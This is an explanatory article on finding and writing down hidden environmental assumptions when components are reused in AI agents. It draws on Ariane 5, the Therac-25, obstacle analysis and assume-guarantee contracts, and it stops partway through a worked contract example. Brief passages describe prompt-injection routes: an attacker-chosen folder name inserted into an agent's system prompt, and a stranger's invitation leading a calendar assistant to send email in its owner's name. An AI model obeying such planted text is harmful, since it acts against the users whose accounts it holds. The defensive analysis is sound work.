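# Making hidden environmental assumptions explicit when reusing components in AI agents

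## Reused components and the assumptions they carry

A hidden environmental assumption is an unrecorded condition that a piece of software's surroundings must meet for the software to work as intended. Most software has many of them. They tend to be harmless in the original system, where the surroundings already meet them, but they can cause problems when someone moves the software elsewhere. Researchers worked out much of the theory in the 1990s for control systems such as those in aircraft and rockets. It now applies to AI agents too, because people build agents largely from parts that others wrote for other purposes.

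A *component* is a part of a system that more than one system can use. In an AI agent, components include the language model, a tool server (a program that gives the agent some ability, such as searching files), an authorizer (a program that decides which requests to allow) and even a plain file of instructions. A component's *environment* is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects, including other components, users, networks and the passing of time. Each component has its own environment, so the language model and the tool server are each part of the other's. The *integrator* is the person or team that puts an existing component into a new system.

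A language model on its own only turns text into more text, and the amount it can take in at once is limited to its *context window*. To make an agent, programmers wrap the model in ordinary software, called the *harness*, which builds the model's input and processes its output. When a task calls for an action, the model produces a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and feeds it all back into the model, repeating this until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call. A *persistent agent* keeps running, or keeps stored state, across many tasks, sessions or days. Such agents often hold passwords or access keys, and they read web pages and messages from strangers.

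Even a simple tool with no errors in its code can have a hidden assumption. Suppose a tool returns the full text of any file the model requests, and its author tested it only on short files. The tool works as long as every file fits in the context window. If a developer reuses it in an agent that searches a law firm's archive, the first long contract overflows the window. Depending on the harness, the agent then stops with an error or loses the start of its conversation.

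### How a component can meet its specification and still fail

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, gave an account of software requirements that explains how this can happen. They separated three kinds of statement. The *requirement*, R, describes what somebody wants to be true in the world. The *specification*, S, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world, using only signals that the machine can receive or send. Then there are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, which other writers call domain knowledge. Jackson and Zave labelled these E; the letter W, for "world", stands for them below. The job is finished when R follows from the other two:

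W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". Both items on the left have to be true for the argument to deliver anything.

Their worked example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, with a small computer that locks and unlocks the barrier. The zoo wants entries never to outnumber payments, and it wants people who have paid to be able to get in. The computer has no sensor for people entering. It gets one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position. The programmer therefore can't implement the first requirement directly and has to rely on how the turnstile behaves. Pushes and entries alternate, so entries can never exceed pushes. A locked barrier does not move, so the computer can prevent pushes. The computer can therefore meet the first requirement by keeping pushes from outnumbering coins.

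The argument also relies on a hydraulic damper, which slows the barrier so that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the last push that has been paid for. Jackson and Zave preferred a machine that waits for part of this time before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

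Suppose the supplier fits the same controller to a lighter turnstile, whose damper holds the barrier for only 300 milliseconds. After the last paid push, the controller waits 700 milliseconds, as S allows, and then locks, but by then a second visitor has walked in free. A tester who compares the controller with its specification will find nothing wrong, because S is true. R fails because W is false for this turnstile. The wait was a sensible refinement on the first turnstile, but it relied on a margin that the second one lacks.

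In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave summed up the later and fuller version of this work by saying that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". This follows from the definitions, because R is a statement about visitors and payments, and the machine is only a means of satisfying it.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that this means the driver wants to set off. Air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver doesn't intend to move. The paper also cites an incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The incident might have come from an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along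 the runway. That assumption fails when a plane aquaplanes, because it moves along the runway without its wheels turning.

Van Lamsweerde also sorted the contents of W into three kinds, which helps with reuse. Some statements hold by natural law, so an integrator can carry them over to any new system. Others are hypotheses about the setting, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. The rest are expectations about behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. Hypotheses and expectations can stop being true when the setting changes, and they make up nearly all of W for an AI agent, since it concerns who is connected to what, who writes which text, and how people use the agent.

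In Jackson and Zave's scheme, W belongs to a project. In practice, it is in the documents or the heads of the team that built the first system, so someone who copies a component out of that system gets S, as working code, without W. An *assume-guarantee contract* is meant to fix this by attaching the relevant part of W to the component. It pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee of what the component does whenever that assumption holds. For the turnstile controller, it might read "if pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart, they will never outnumber coins". An integrator who reads this knows what to measure on the new turnstile. Showing that the assumption holds there, by proof, a check or other evidence, is called *discharging* it.

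The contract does not change the code. If the pushes come faster than the contract assumes, the guarantee no longer holds and the controller may do anything. Someone still has to check how fast the pushes will come before installing the controller, but the contract makes it clear to the integrator that this needs checking.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-documented case of a component failing in this way is a navigation unit on Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board that Lions chaired, explains unusually clearly what went wrong and who made which decisions.

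The inertial reference system measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the data to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as the one then flying on Ariane 4, especially in its software.

Part of that software aligns the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still on the pad. After lift-off its results are meaningless, because the program treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. Ariane 4 kept the function running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. Repeating the normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, which could have made them miss a short launch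 window. The engineers let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, because the ground equipment needed that long to take back control. The crew used this restart once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it for commonality. Lions presumed that the motive was a reluctance to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before the command to ignite the main engine, so the function ran for about 40 seconds of flight.

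One of its results is the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program computed this as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. A larger value causes an error called an exception, and the code had no protection against one at this conversion.

The gap was deliberate. The project had set a target of 80% for the maximum workload of the unit's computer, and every protective check uses some computing time. Engineers therefore analysed each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The inquiry found no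 reference to the justification in the source code and concluded that the volume of documents had unintentionally obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

On Ariane 4 the bias stayed in range. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different early trajectory, on which horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the value overflowed in the standby unit, which shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, when the alignment function had about ten seconds left to run, by the report's timings. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern instead of flight data, and the main computer processed the pattern as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the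 oncoming air, began to disintegrate at about 39 seconds, and destroyed itself as designed.

In Jackson and Zave's terms the two rockets compare as follows.

| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R: what the project wanted | The launcher holds its planned path | The same |
| S: what the unit does | Measures orientation and movement; runs the alignment function for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode; stores the horizontal bias in 16 bits; on any exception, reports the failure and shuts down | Practically the same |
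| W, on the trajectory | The bias stays within 16 bits while the function runs. True, with a margin | False. Horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast |
| W, on exceptions | An out-of-range bias means broken hardware in one unit, and the other unit can take over. A reasonable belief | False. Both units were healthy and both overflowed |
| Does R follow? | Yes | No |

The last assumption in the table depended on the one above it. If a healthy unit can never produce an oversized value, then an oversized value means the hardware has broken, and switching to the backup is the right response. Once the trajectory assumption no longer held, neither did the last one, and the backup gave no protection because it ran the same software on the same flight. Lions traced the shutdown rule to a habit within the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware faults.

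The navigation unit did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong for Ariane 5, since a navigation unit ought to supply navigation data for the whole flight. The inquiry blamed "specification and design errors", and found that the supplier was only following the specification it had received, which required a shutdown on any exception and did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. The main computer's program contained a second hidden assumption, that whatever it received from the active unit was flight data. This assumption mattered only after the first had failed.

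### Would a contract have prevented it?

Six months after the inquiry, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Design by Contract* that the Ariane failure was a reuse error, specifically an error in how the reused code was specified. They said the requirement that the bias fit into 16 bits appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code. Arguing that "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!", they wanted every reusable routine to state its preconditions (what must be true of its inputs) in the programming language itself. Their model was Eiffel, a language that Meyer's company sold and that had this facility built in. For Ariane, they proposed a single line at the start of the conversion routine, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, which they thought would probably have saved the rocket.

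They thought the line might have helped in three ways. Testers could have switched the check on and caught the overflow before flight. The check could also have stayed on during flight, though they doubted that the workload limit would have allowed it. Most important to them, quality reviewers would have read the precondition and verified that every use of the routine on Ariane 5 satisfied it.

Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) examines these routes one at a time. Garlington had written flight-control software for military aircraft, and his objections are mostly about how such projects run. For the review to work, someone must write the assertion, even though the team considered the overflow improbable, and must write it correctly. The right people must read it and give it enough attention among many others. They must also have the data to judge it. This last point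 is the hardest to answer, because the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a reviewer at the supplier could have read the precondition carefully and still had nothing to compare it with.

He also found faults in the proposed line. It takes an integer as input, but the error arose in converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before it reached the check. It has no lower bound, so it accepts any negative value, even one too far below zero for the format to hold. And the right maximum depends on how the program scales the number. These are slips in a two-page article and easy to fix. Still, two experts got the precondition partly wrong even though they wrote it after the accident and had the inquiry's report, which suggests that engineers working years earlier might have done so too.

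An assertion checked only during testing would have missed the fault, because no test of the unit used the Ariane 5 trajectory. If the assertion had stayed on in flight, violating it would have raised an exception, and the specification required a shutdown on any exception. Unless someone had also changed that rule, the assertion would have stopped both units just as the overflow did.

In *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, part of a long Usenet argument, Eachus (1997) argued that the assertion did exist "in lots of places, including the code", along with pages on the conversion and volumes on running the alignment software after lift-off. He said the decision to treat an oversized value as a hardware fault came with a proof and was "perfectly correct" on Ariane 4. But nobody, he wrote, had been assigned to compare the Ariane 4 software's specification with that of Ariane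 5. He guessed that one engineer with that assignment would have found the conflict.

Parts of Eachus's account do not match the official inquiry. He wrote that five of the seven variables were protected, but the inquiry counted four and found no justification in the source code for leaving the others unprotected. His word "proof" also seems to give the engineers too much credit. According to Lions, when the designers decided to leave the bias unprotected, they had not analysed or fully understood what values it might take if the alignment software kept running after lift-off. Ariane 4 was safe because its trajectory kept the value low, but the engineers seem to have been right about this without quite having shown it. Jézéquel and Meyer were similarly generous in calling the original analysis correct for the old trajectory. The inquiry does support Eachus's main point, that nobody compared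 the unit with the new rocket.

Dewar, a strong advocate of the rival language Ada, objected more narrowly to crediting one language with the power to prevent the crash. He called this "entirely unjustified" because almost any extra care in this area, such as a proof or a code review, would have avoided it. He did not dispute that a component's interface should state what it requires of its users. On the web page where he collected comments from Dewar and others, Jézéquel conceded that design by contract was neither sufficient nor necessary, but wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This concession resolves most of the disagreement about Ariane, though it leaves open whether assertions in code are a practical place to keep such assumptions.

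In an exchange with Meyer, David Gillon objected that the Ariane project had reused a complete hardware inertial unit, rather than selecting a software module (Meyer and Gillon, 2000). If so, a precondition on a routine inside the unit would have been in the wrong place. The people who chose the unit would have needed the limit stated for the unit as a whole, in terms they could compare with a flight plan, such as a maximum horizontal velocity within a given number of seconds. An integrator who installs a tool server without reading its source code likewise needs limits stated for the whole server, in terms they can compare with their intended use.

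The debate conflated two failures. In the first, the assumption was not attached to the component. The Lions board noted that the unit's specification did not state the operating restrictions that followed from how its designers had built it. The board said such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer were addressing this failure, and a contract does fix it, even when the designers know little about the environment, because the limit comes from the code. Anyone who reads a conversion to 16 bits can write down that the value must fit in 16 bits, without having seen a trajectory.

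In the second case, nobody checked the assumption when the component moved. A contract does not fix this, because checking the assumption requires facts about the new environment, which the component's author usually lacks, and a person responsible for comparing the assumption with those facts. On Ariane 5, the supplier's specification did not include the trajectory, and the partners who agreed to leave it out did not compare the trajectory with the unit's limits themselves. If they had attached a perfect contract to the unit and changed nothing else, the rocket might well still have broken up.

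A check can sometimes catch an assumption that nobody has written down. The board found that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals from the predicted flight, on a turntable that imitated the rocket's rotation, would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed it if they had included the real units. The project had planned to include them but reversed the decision in 1992, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this but saw a definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own tests or by its record on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Garlington based his alternative on this evidence, and he seems to be right that, for Ariane, one realistic test would have done more than any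 number of assertions.

That remedy depends on having a realistic test to run. Ariane 5 had a predicted trajectory that engineers could simulate on the ground. Nobody has the equivalent for an agent that will spend months reading messages from strangers, so its integrator cannot rely on testing to reveal unwritten assumptions and has more reason to want them in writing. The Ariane 5 inquiry recommended both remedies. It asked the project to identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and to check them against the restrictions on that equipment's use. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and running complete simulations before every mission.

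Components reused in persistent agents often depend on three assumptions that were reasonable in their original settings. The first is that a connection from the same machine comes from a program the machine's owner trusts. The second is that whoever wrote the text a component reads had the right to give it instructions. The third is that the component will run only briefly, so the permissions, instructions and stored data it starts with will still be valid when it stops.

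## Finding the assumptions before a component is reused

Most components depend on more than those three assumptions, and an integrator has to find the others before anyone can write them down or check them. The old system is a good place to start, because the new one may not do everything the old one did for the component.

### What the old environment did for the component

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Engineers had made both by adding a computer to older machines, and the hardware could still work without the computer and kept its own protection. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in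 an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection, since software could do much of the checking.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, so the main danger was a strong beam with the wrong equipment in front of it. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, this could happen if an operator selected X-rays and then switched to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting up. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e". Her patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later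 simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died of complications five months later.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the error blew a fuse in the hardware interlock, and nobody was hurt. Nobody recognised the software fault until after the Therac-25 accidents. The code relied on the assumption that something else would stop the beam if the software set the machine up wrongly. Its safety record on the Therac-20 was therefore a record of the software and the interlocks together. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself.

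An integrator can therefore begin by listing every safeguard that surrounded the component in its old system, including people. For each one, the integrator should find out what it stopped, how often, and what will do the same job in the new system. Suppose developers approved each command from a coding assistant before it ran, and a team now reuses that assistant in an agent that works overnight. The assistant's good record leaves out every bad command that a developer refused. The log of refusals is the equivalent of the blown fuses, and each entry is a command that the overnight agent might have run.

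Any replacement safeguard should be independent of the component. In the 2017 retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that where engineers still install hardware backups, software often controls them. Having a language model approve its own commands has a similar weakness.

This step only works if the integrator knows what the system reuses. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. The integrator can also miss conditions that protected the component by accident. Ariane 4's slower early acceleration kept the navigation unit's numbers in range, but nobody would have listed it as a safeguard.

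### Working backwards from a goal

*Obstacle analysis* can find accidental protection of this kind because it starts from what could go wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier set it out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). The analyst takes a goal, negates it, and asks what could make the negation true. Given the known facts about the domain, Dom, an obstacle O to a goal G must satisfy two conditions:

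O, Dom ⊢ ¬G

O, Dom ⊬ false

The first line means that the goal G fails if the obstacle O happens. The second means that O does not contradict the known facts, so it could happen. G therefore depends on the assumption that O does not happen, and the integrator's list should include such an assumption for every obstacle.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from goals narrow enough to assign to a single person, device or program, because obstacles to a broad goal are too vague to judge. They give both formal techniques and informal prompts for finding obstacles. For example, information that a component needs might be missing, late, wrong, out of date, forgotten, or confused with information about something else.

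Take an authorizer that lets an agent delete a file after the user approves. The goal is that the agent deletes only what the user has agreed to delete, and its negation is that the agent deletes something else. The prompts suggest several ways this could happen:

- The user approved on Monday, and a colleague put new contents in the file on Tuesday (out of date).
- The user meant a different file with the same name (confused).
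- The user added "but keep the invoices", and the harness lost this condition during *compaction*, when it replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary (forgotten).

Each of these gives an assumption, such as that files do not change between approval and deletion.

The results depend on what the analyst knows. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if ruling out all of them guarantees the goal, but they stress that completeness is relative to the known facts. They return to the assumption that a plane's wheels turn whenever it moves along the runway. An analyst who knows that wheels can't turn if they are retracted, blocked or aquaplaning will find three obstacles. The set is complete only if the analyst also knows that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Someone who has never heard of aquaplaning will find only two and may think the set is complete.

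Analysts can also find the right obstacle and then dismiss it. In March 1983, AECL produced a fault tree (a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes) for the Therac-25. According to Leveson, it included the event "Computer selects wrong mode", but the analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, excluded any that remained, and gave the event a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justification.

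### Following data across trust boundaries

When the worry is an attacker, an integrator can narrow the search by following the data, because an attacker has to get data into the system somewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can use its files, browser, command line and stored passwords. They mapped how data moves through the program and found three main *trust boundaries*, where the program takes in something it does not control and turns it into a privileged action. These are the points where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools, and where the agent contacts outside resources over the network. At each boundary they asked:

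- What attacker-controlled data crosses it?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which code mediates between the two?

One of OpenClaw's published flaws shows how to apply the questions. The program inserted the name of its working folder into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives. The data is the folder name, which can contain line breaks and any words an attacker chooses. The privileged operation is treating the name as part of the model's trusted instructions. The code in between is the function that builds the prompt, and it did not clean the name first. The hidden assumption is that anyone who can name a folder on the machine is allowed to give the agent instructions.

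These questions are quick to ask and point to particular pieces of code. But they only cover attacks, and neither the Ariane 5 failure nor the Therac-25 accidents involved an attacker. They also depend on drawing the boundaries in the right places, which is difficult when a program trusts a whole class of senders, as OpenClaw did with connections from its own machine. Zhang and colleagues left out weaknesses in audit logs and most denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust a system's resources. Anyone integrating a persistent agent needs to consider both.

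### Changing the environment on purpose

An integrator can also test what a component depends on by recording how it behaves in a test environment, with copied data and credentials that can do no harm, then changing one condition and comparing the results. Useful changes include moving the clock forward a month, restarting the component halfway through a task, revoking an access key, filling the disk, and running a second copy at the same time. Suppose a tool saves an agent's notes by reading a file, adding a line and writing the whole file back. This works when only one copy is running, but when there are two, each sometimes erases the other's notes. The test shows that the tool's author had assumed only one copy would run.

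The comparison matters because some assumptions fail without an error message. Sihler, Gerstl and Pfrenger (2026), in *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis*, found ten assumptions in an eight-line script written in R, a language for statistics. The script stops if a required package is missing, but it prints a wrong result if the data do not meet the conditions of its statistical test. Sihler and colleagues suggest running old scripts in several candidate environments and comparing the results to work out which environment the author probably used. An integrator can use the same comparison to find which changes matter.

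Running a component in different environments and comparing the results can reveal assumptions that nobody has thought of, but only if somebody changes a condition the component depends on. A language model may also give different answers to the same input, so the integrator needs several runs in each environment before attributing a difference to the change.

### What automated discovery achieves

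Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit, a tool that searches source code for risky operations without their usual check. A missing check often indicates an assumption. For example, code that opens any file path it receives relies on every path coming from someone allowed to access that file. The team wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, a program that matches patterns in code, and 30 queries for CodeQL, which can also account for checks in helper functions. They based these on 229 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that OpenClaw published before April 2026, then tested them once on 217 later ones. *Recall*, the share of known flaws that a tool detects, rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL.

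The rules did about as well on new flaws as on the ones used to write them, which is encouraging, but the scoring was generous. For each advisory, the tools scanned only the files that the fix had changed, and a warning anywhere in the production code counted as a detection, even if it was unrelated to the flaw. Rules that produce many warnings will therefore score well. On the full OpenClaw program, CodeQL gave 3,756 warnings with the new queries, compared with 216 from the standard queries that finished running. One reviewer checked 50 warnings, half from each tool, and judged 6 correct, a *precision* of 12%. All six came from narrow rules, so those are probably the best place for an integrator with limited time to start.

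ClawAudit did worst on flawed code that looks normal. Across all the advisories, it caught only 37.5% of the flaws caused by a missing entry in a list of forbidden items when it used Semgrep, and 50% when it used CodeQL. It also struggled to tell whether a user was entitled to a particular resource. A reader can't tell that a list is incomplete without knowing what should be on it, and that information is usually outside the code.

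*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) starts from written requirements instead. A small language model flags words that seem underspecified, such as "quickly". A larger model then generates the assumptions each word might hide, and an analyst confirms or corrects them before the system rewrites the requirement. Singh and colleagues built a dataset of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, and report a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.79. A keyword search scored 0.46, and a language model with a simple prompt scored 0.62.

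These results may be less impressive than they look. Singh and colleagues describe a labelling process that uses a language model, so the score may partly measure how well two models agree. They also counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a label, so "within 200 milliseconds" could match "within two seconds". The more basic problem is that HiddenLens ties every assumption to a word in the requirement, although its designers define hidden assumptions as ones that leave no trace in the text. For example, Ariane's rule to shut down on any exception relied on a hidden assumption but contained no vague words.

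Developers sometimes write an assumption down where an integrator is unlikely to look. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, cite an earlier count of 3,084 assumptions in the code comments of nine deep-learning frameworks. One comment in TensorFlow reads "Looks like there is an assumption that weight has only one user". They then tested whether models could recognise assumptions in the issues, code changes and change requests of two frameworks. A small model called ALBERT reached an F1 score of 0.958, and the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.886. The general-purpose models tested are now about two years old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Even a perfect classifier would find only assumptions that somebody had already noticed.

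Analysing the code can reveal some assumptions that nobody recorded. Sihler and colleagues ran a prototype on 8,160 real R projects and found that 14.6% contained scripts with unstated dependencies on one another, such as a variable that one script creates and another uses. They acknowledge that Rice's theorem limits this kind of analysis, because it implies that no program can answer every question about what other programs will do.

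Complaints are another good source of hidden assumptions. Adewole, Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *When Developers Build Security Tools for Themselves*, studied 196 online discussions and found that developers tend to state their requirements only when a tool falls short. Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, suggest reading trouble tickets that staff closed because "everything worked as expected", since the users in those cases had expected something different.

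### A list of questions to reuse

Harel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list the assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum. It gave thirteen, including that there is no friction, but missed that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. It answered correctly when they asked directly which points were fixed and how many dimensions the motion had. They concluded that an omission like this should become a standard question for other systems. Newer models might well list all fifteen assumptions, but the advice is still useful because people also forget to mention things they know until somebody asks.

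The questions below apply this idea to agents. An integrator should answer each one separately for the old and new environments. Any difference goes on the list of assumptions, and so does any question that nobody can answer.

| Topic | Questions | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Which people, programs and machines can send it anything? | Only the owner's programs can connect |
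| Authorship of inputs | Who can write the text it reads, including file names, tool results and saved notes? | Everything in the shared folder comes from staff |
| Lifetime and state | How long does it run between restarts? What does it keep, and what could change in the meantime? | Somebody restarts it every day |
| Identity | How does it tell users, files and sessions apart? | Each installation serves one person |
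| Authority | What can it do with its keys and permissions, and who can cause it to use them? | The access key can only read data |
| Concurrency | Can two copies run, or two requests arrive, at once? Can a task stop halfway? | Nothing else edits the file during a task |
| Resources | How much memory, disk space, money and context window does it need, and what happens when they run out? | Every document fits in the context window |
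| Who is watching | Who sees its errors, how soon, and can they stop it? | Someone at the keyboard reads every message |

Harel and colleagues give examples that fit two of the rows. In 1991 a Patriot missile defence system missed an incoming missile because small timing errors had built up. They connect this fault with an assumption that operators would reset the system often. Their other example is a business program that prints an error message and stops, which is fine as long as a person is there to respond.

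### When to stop

One objection is that the list of possible assumptions has no end. Harel and colleagues accept that even asking about every pair of parts may be impractical in a large system. A system with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs. The list can remain incomplete even for a system that its designers have proved correct, so completeness is not a usable test for when to stop looking.

A better rule is to rank each assumption by the damage the component could do if the assumption were false. The integrator first lists which files the component can change, which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and whom it can contact. For example, a calendar assistant might be able to send email from its owner's account. If it wrongly assumes that only colleagues write the invitations it receives, a stranger might get it to send messages in the owner's name. Wrongly assuming that everyone is in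 the same time zone would make someone miss a meeting, which is less harmful, so the integrator should deal with the assumption about invitations first.

The ranking has to include damage that a component can cause through other components. Ariane 5's navigation unit could not move the engine nozzles itself, but the main computer moved them in response to whatever the unit sent.

The integrator works down the ranking and stops when the system's owner would accept, without further protection, the worst result of any remaining assumption being false. Van Lamsweerde and Letier likewise end their analysis when the remaining obstacles are acceptable as they stand, although they want an exhaustive search where safety or security is at stake. They leave the threshold for what is acceptable to a separate analysis of risks and costs.

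In his course slides, van Lamsweerde assesses obstacles by both likelihood and severity. That works when there is good evidence about likelihood, but when a component is reused, the evidence usually comes from the old environment. The Ariane engineers relied on margins that held on Ariane 4, and AECL's tiny probabilities had no stated basis. An integrator can often work out the possible damage from the component's permissions before knowing much about the new environment. It is therefore safer to rank assumptions by possible damage first, and to lower the rank of an unlikely one only when there is evidence from the new system.

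The drawback is that a powerful component will have many far-fetched assumptions near the top of its list. Often the easiest solution is to give the component less power. If the calendar assistant can only draft emails for its owner to send, every assumption that could have led to an unwanted email becomes less important, including those nobody has thought of. AECL did something similar after the Therac-25 accidents when it added hardware safeguards, which can protect a patient even from software errors that nobody has found.

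## Writing an assumption as a contract that can be checked

After ranking a component's assumptions, an integrator has to write the important ones in a form that someone can check. A note such as "only staff write these documents" helps, but it leaves out which component depends on the condition and what goes wrong if it is false. An assume-guarantee contract, like the one for the turnstile controller, records both. A mathematical theory of contracts, mostly elementary set theory, can also be used to work out what a whole system assumes from its components' contracts.

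### What a contract means

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, developed the theory for industries such as car-making and aerospace, where a manufacturer assembles parts from many suppliers. It starts from *behaviours*. A behaviour is the complete history of one run, including every message and value that matters. A component M is the set of behaviours it allows. An assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the environment does what the component needs, and a guarantee G is the set in which the component does what it should. The component satisfies the contract C = (A, G) if

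M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour that the component allows and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Equivalently, M ∩ A ∩ ¬G = ∅, where ¬G is the set of all behaviours outside G. A tester can therefore prove that the component breaks its contract by finding one run in which the assumption held and the guarantee failed. A free entry through the lighter turnstile does not count, because the pushes there come faster than the contract assumes.

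An environment E is also a set of behaviours, and it is valid for the contract if E ⊆ A. The component's author can check M against the contract once. The integrator has to check E ⊆ A again for every new system, which nobody did for Ariane 5.

An author can make almost any component satisfy a contract by assuming enough about its environment. If A is empty, every component passes and no environment is valid. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) call this incompatibility in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*. For an agent that reads the web, assuming that no text will ever contain a misleading instruction comes close to this. The integrator's check will reveal the problem, which the component's own tests will miss.

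Three operations make contracts useful for reuse.

Two contracts with different guarantees can be equivalent, because the behaviours in G that fall outside A don't affect which components satisfy the contract. *Saturation* removes this ambiguity by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, which adds every behaviour that breaks the assumption. The same components still satisfy the contract, and the same environments are still valid.

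A saturated contract (A′, G′) *refines* (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any component that satisfies (A′, G′) can then replace one that satisfied (A, G).

*Composition* gives the contract of two components working together. For saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The guarantees simply combine. The assumptions need an extra term, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), because each component is part of the other's environment and may already supply some of what the other needs. A behaviour that breaks either guarantee can't happen while both components satisfy their contracts, so the outside environment doesn't need to prevent it.

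### A search tool and a planner

Suppose an agent has a search tool that finds passages in a collection of documents, and a planner, which is a language model that reads the passages and lists the steps the agent should take. Five variables describe a run:

- d is the length in words of the longest document in the collection.
- w is 1 if staff wrote every document in the collection, and 0 otherwise.
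- r is the length in words of the text that the tool passes to the planner.
- v is 1 if staff wrote all of that text, and 0 otherwise.
- k is 1 if the user or a member of staff asked for every step in the plan, and 0 otherwise.

The tool can index documents of up to 20,000 words. It returns at most five passages of 800 words each, copied exactly. The planner works reliably on up to 6,000 words, provided that staff wrote them.

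| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | d ≤ 20,000 | r ≤ 4,000, and if w = 1 then v = 1 |
| Planner | r ≤ 6,000 and v = 1 | k = 1 |

After saturating and composing these contracts, we still have r and v in the result, although they describe text that passes between the two components and that nobody outside controls. Benveniste and colleagues give a rule for eliminating such variables. The new assumption keeps an outside condition only if the old assumption holds for every value of r and v. The new guarantee keeps an outcome if the old guarantee allows it for at least one value. For the assumption, there are three cases:

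- If d > 20,000, the tool's guarantee lapses. It might return 10,000 words, which is too many for the planner, so the new assumption has to exclude this case.
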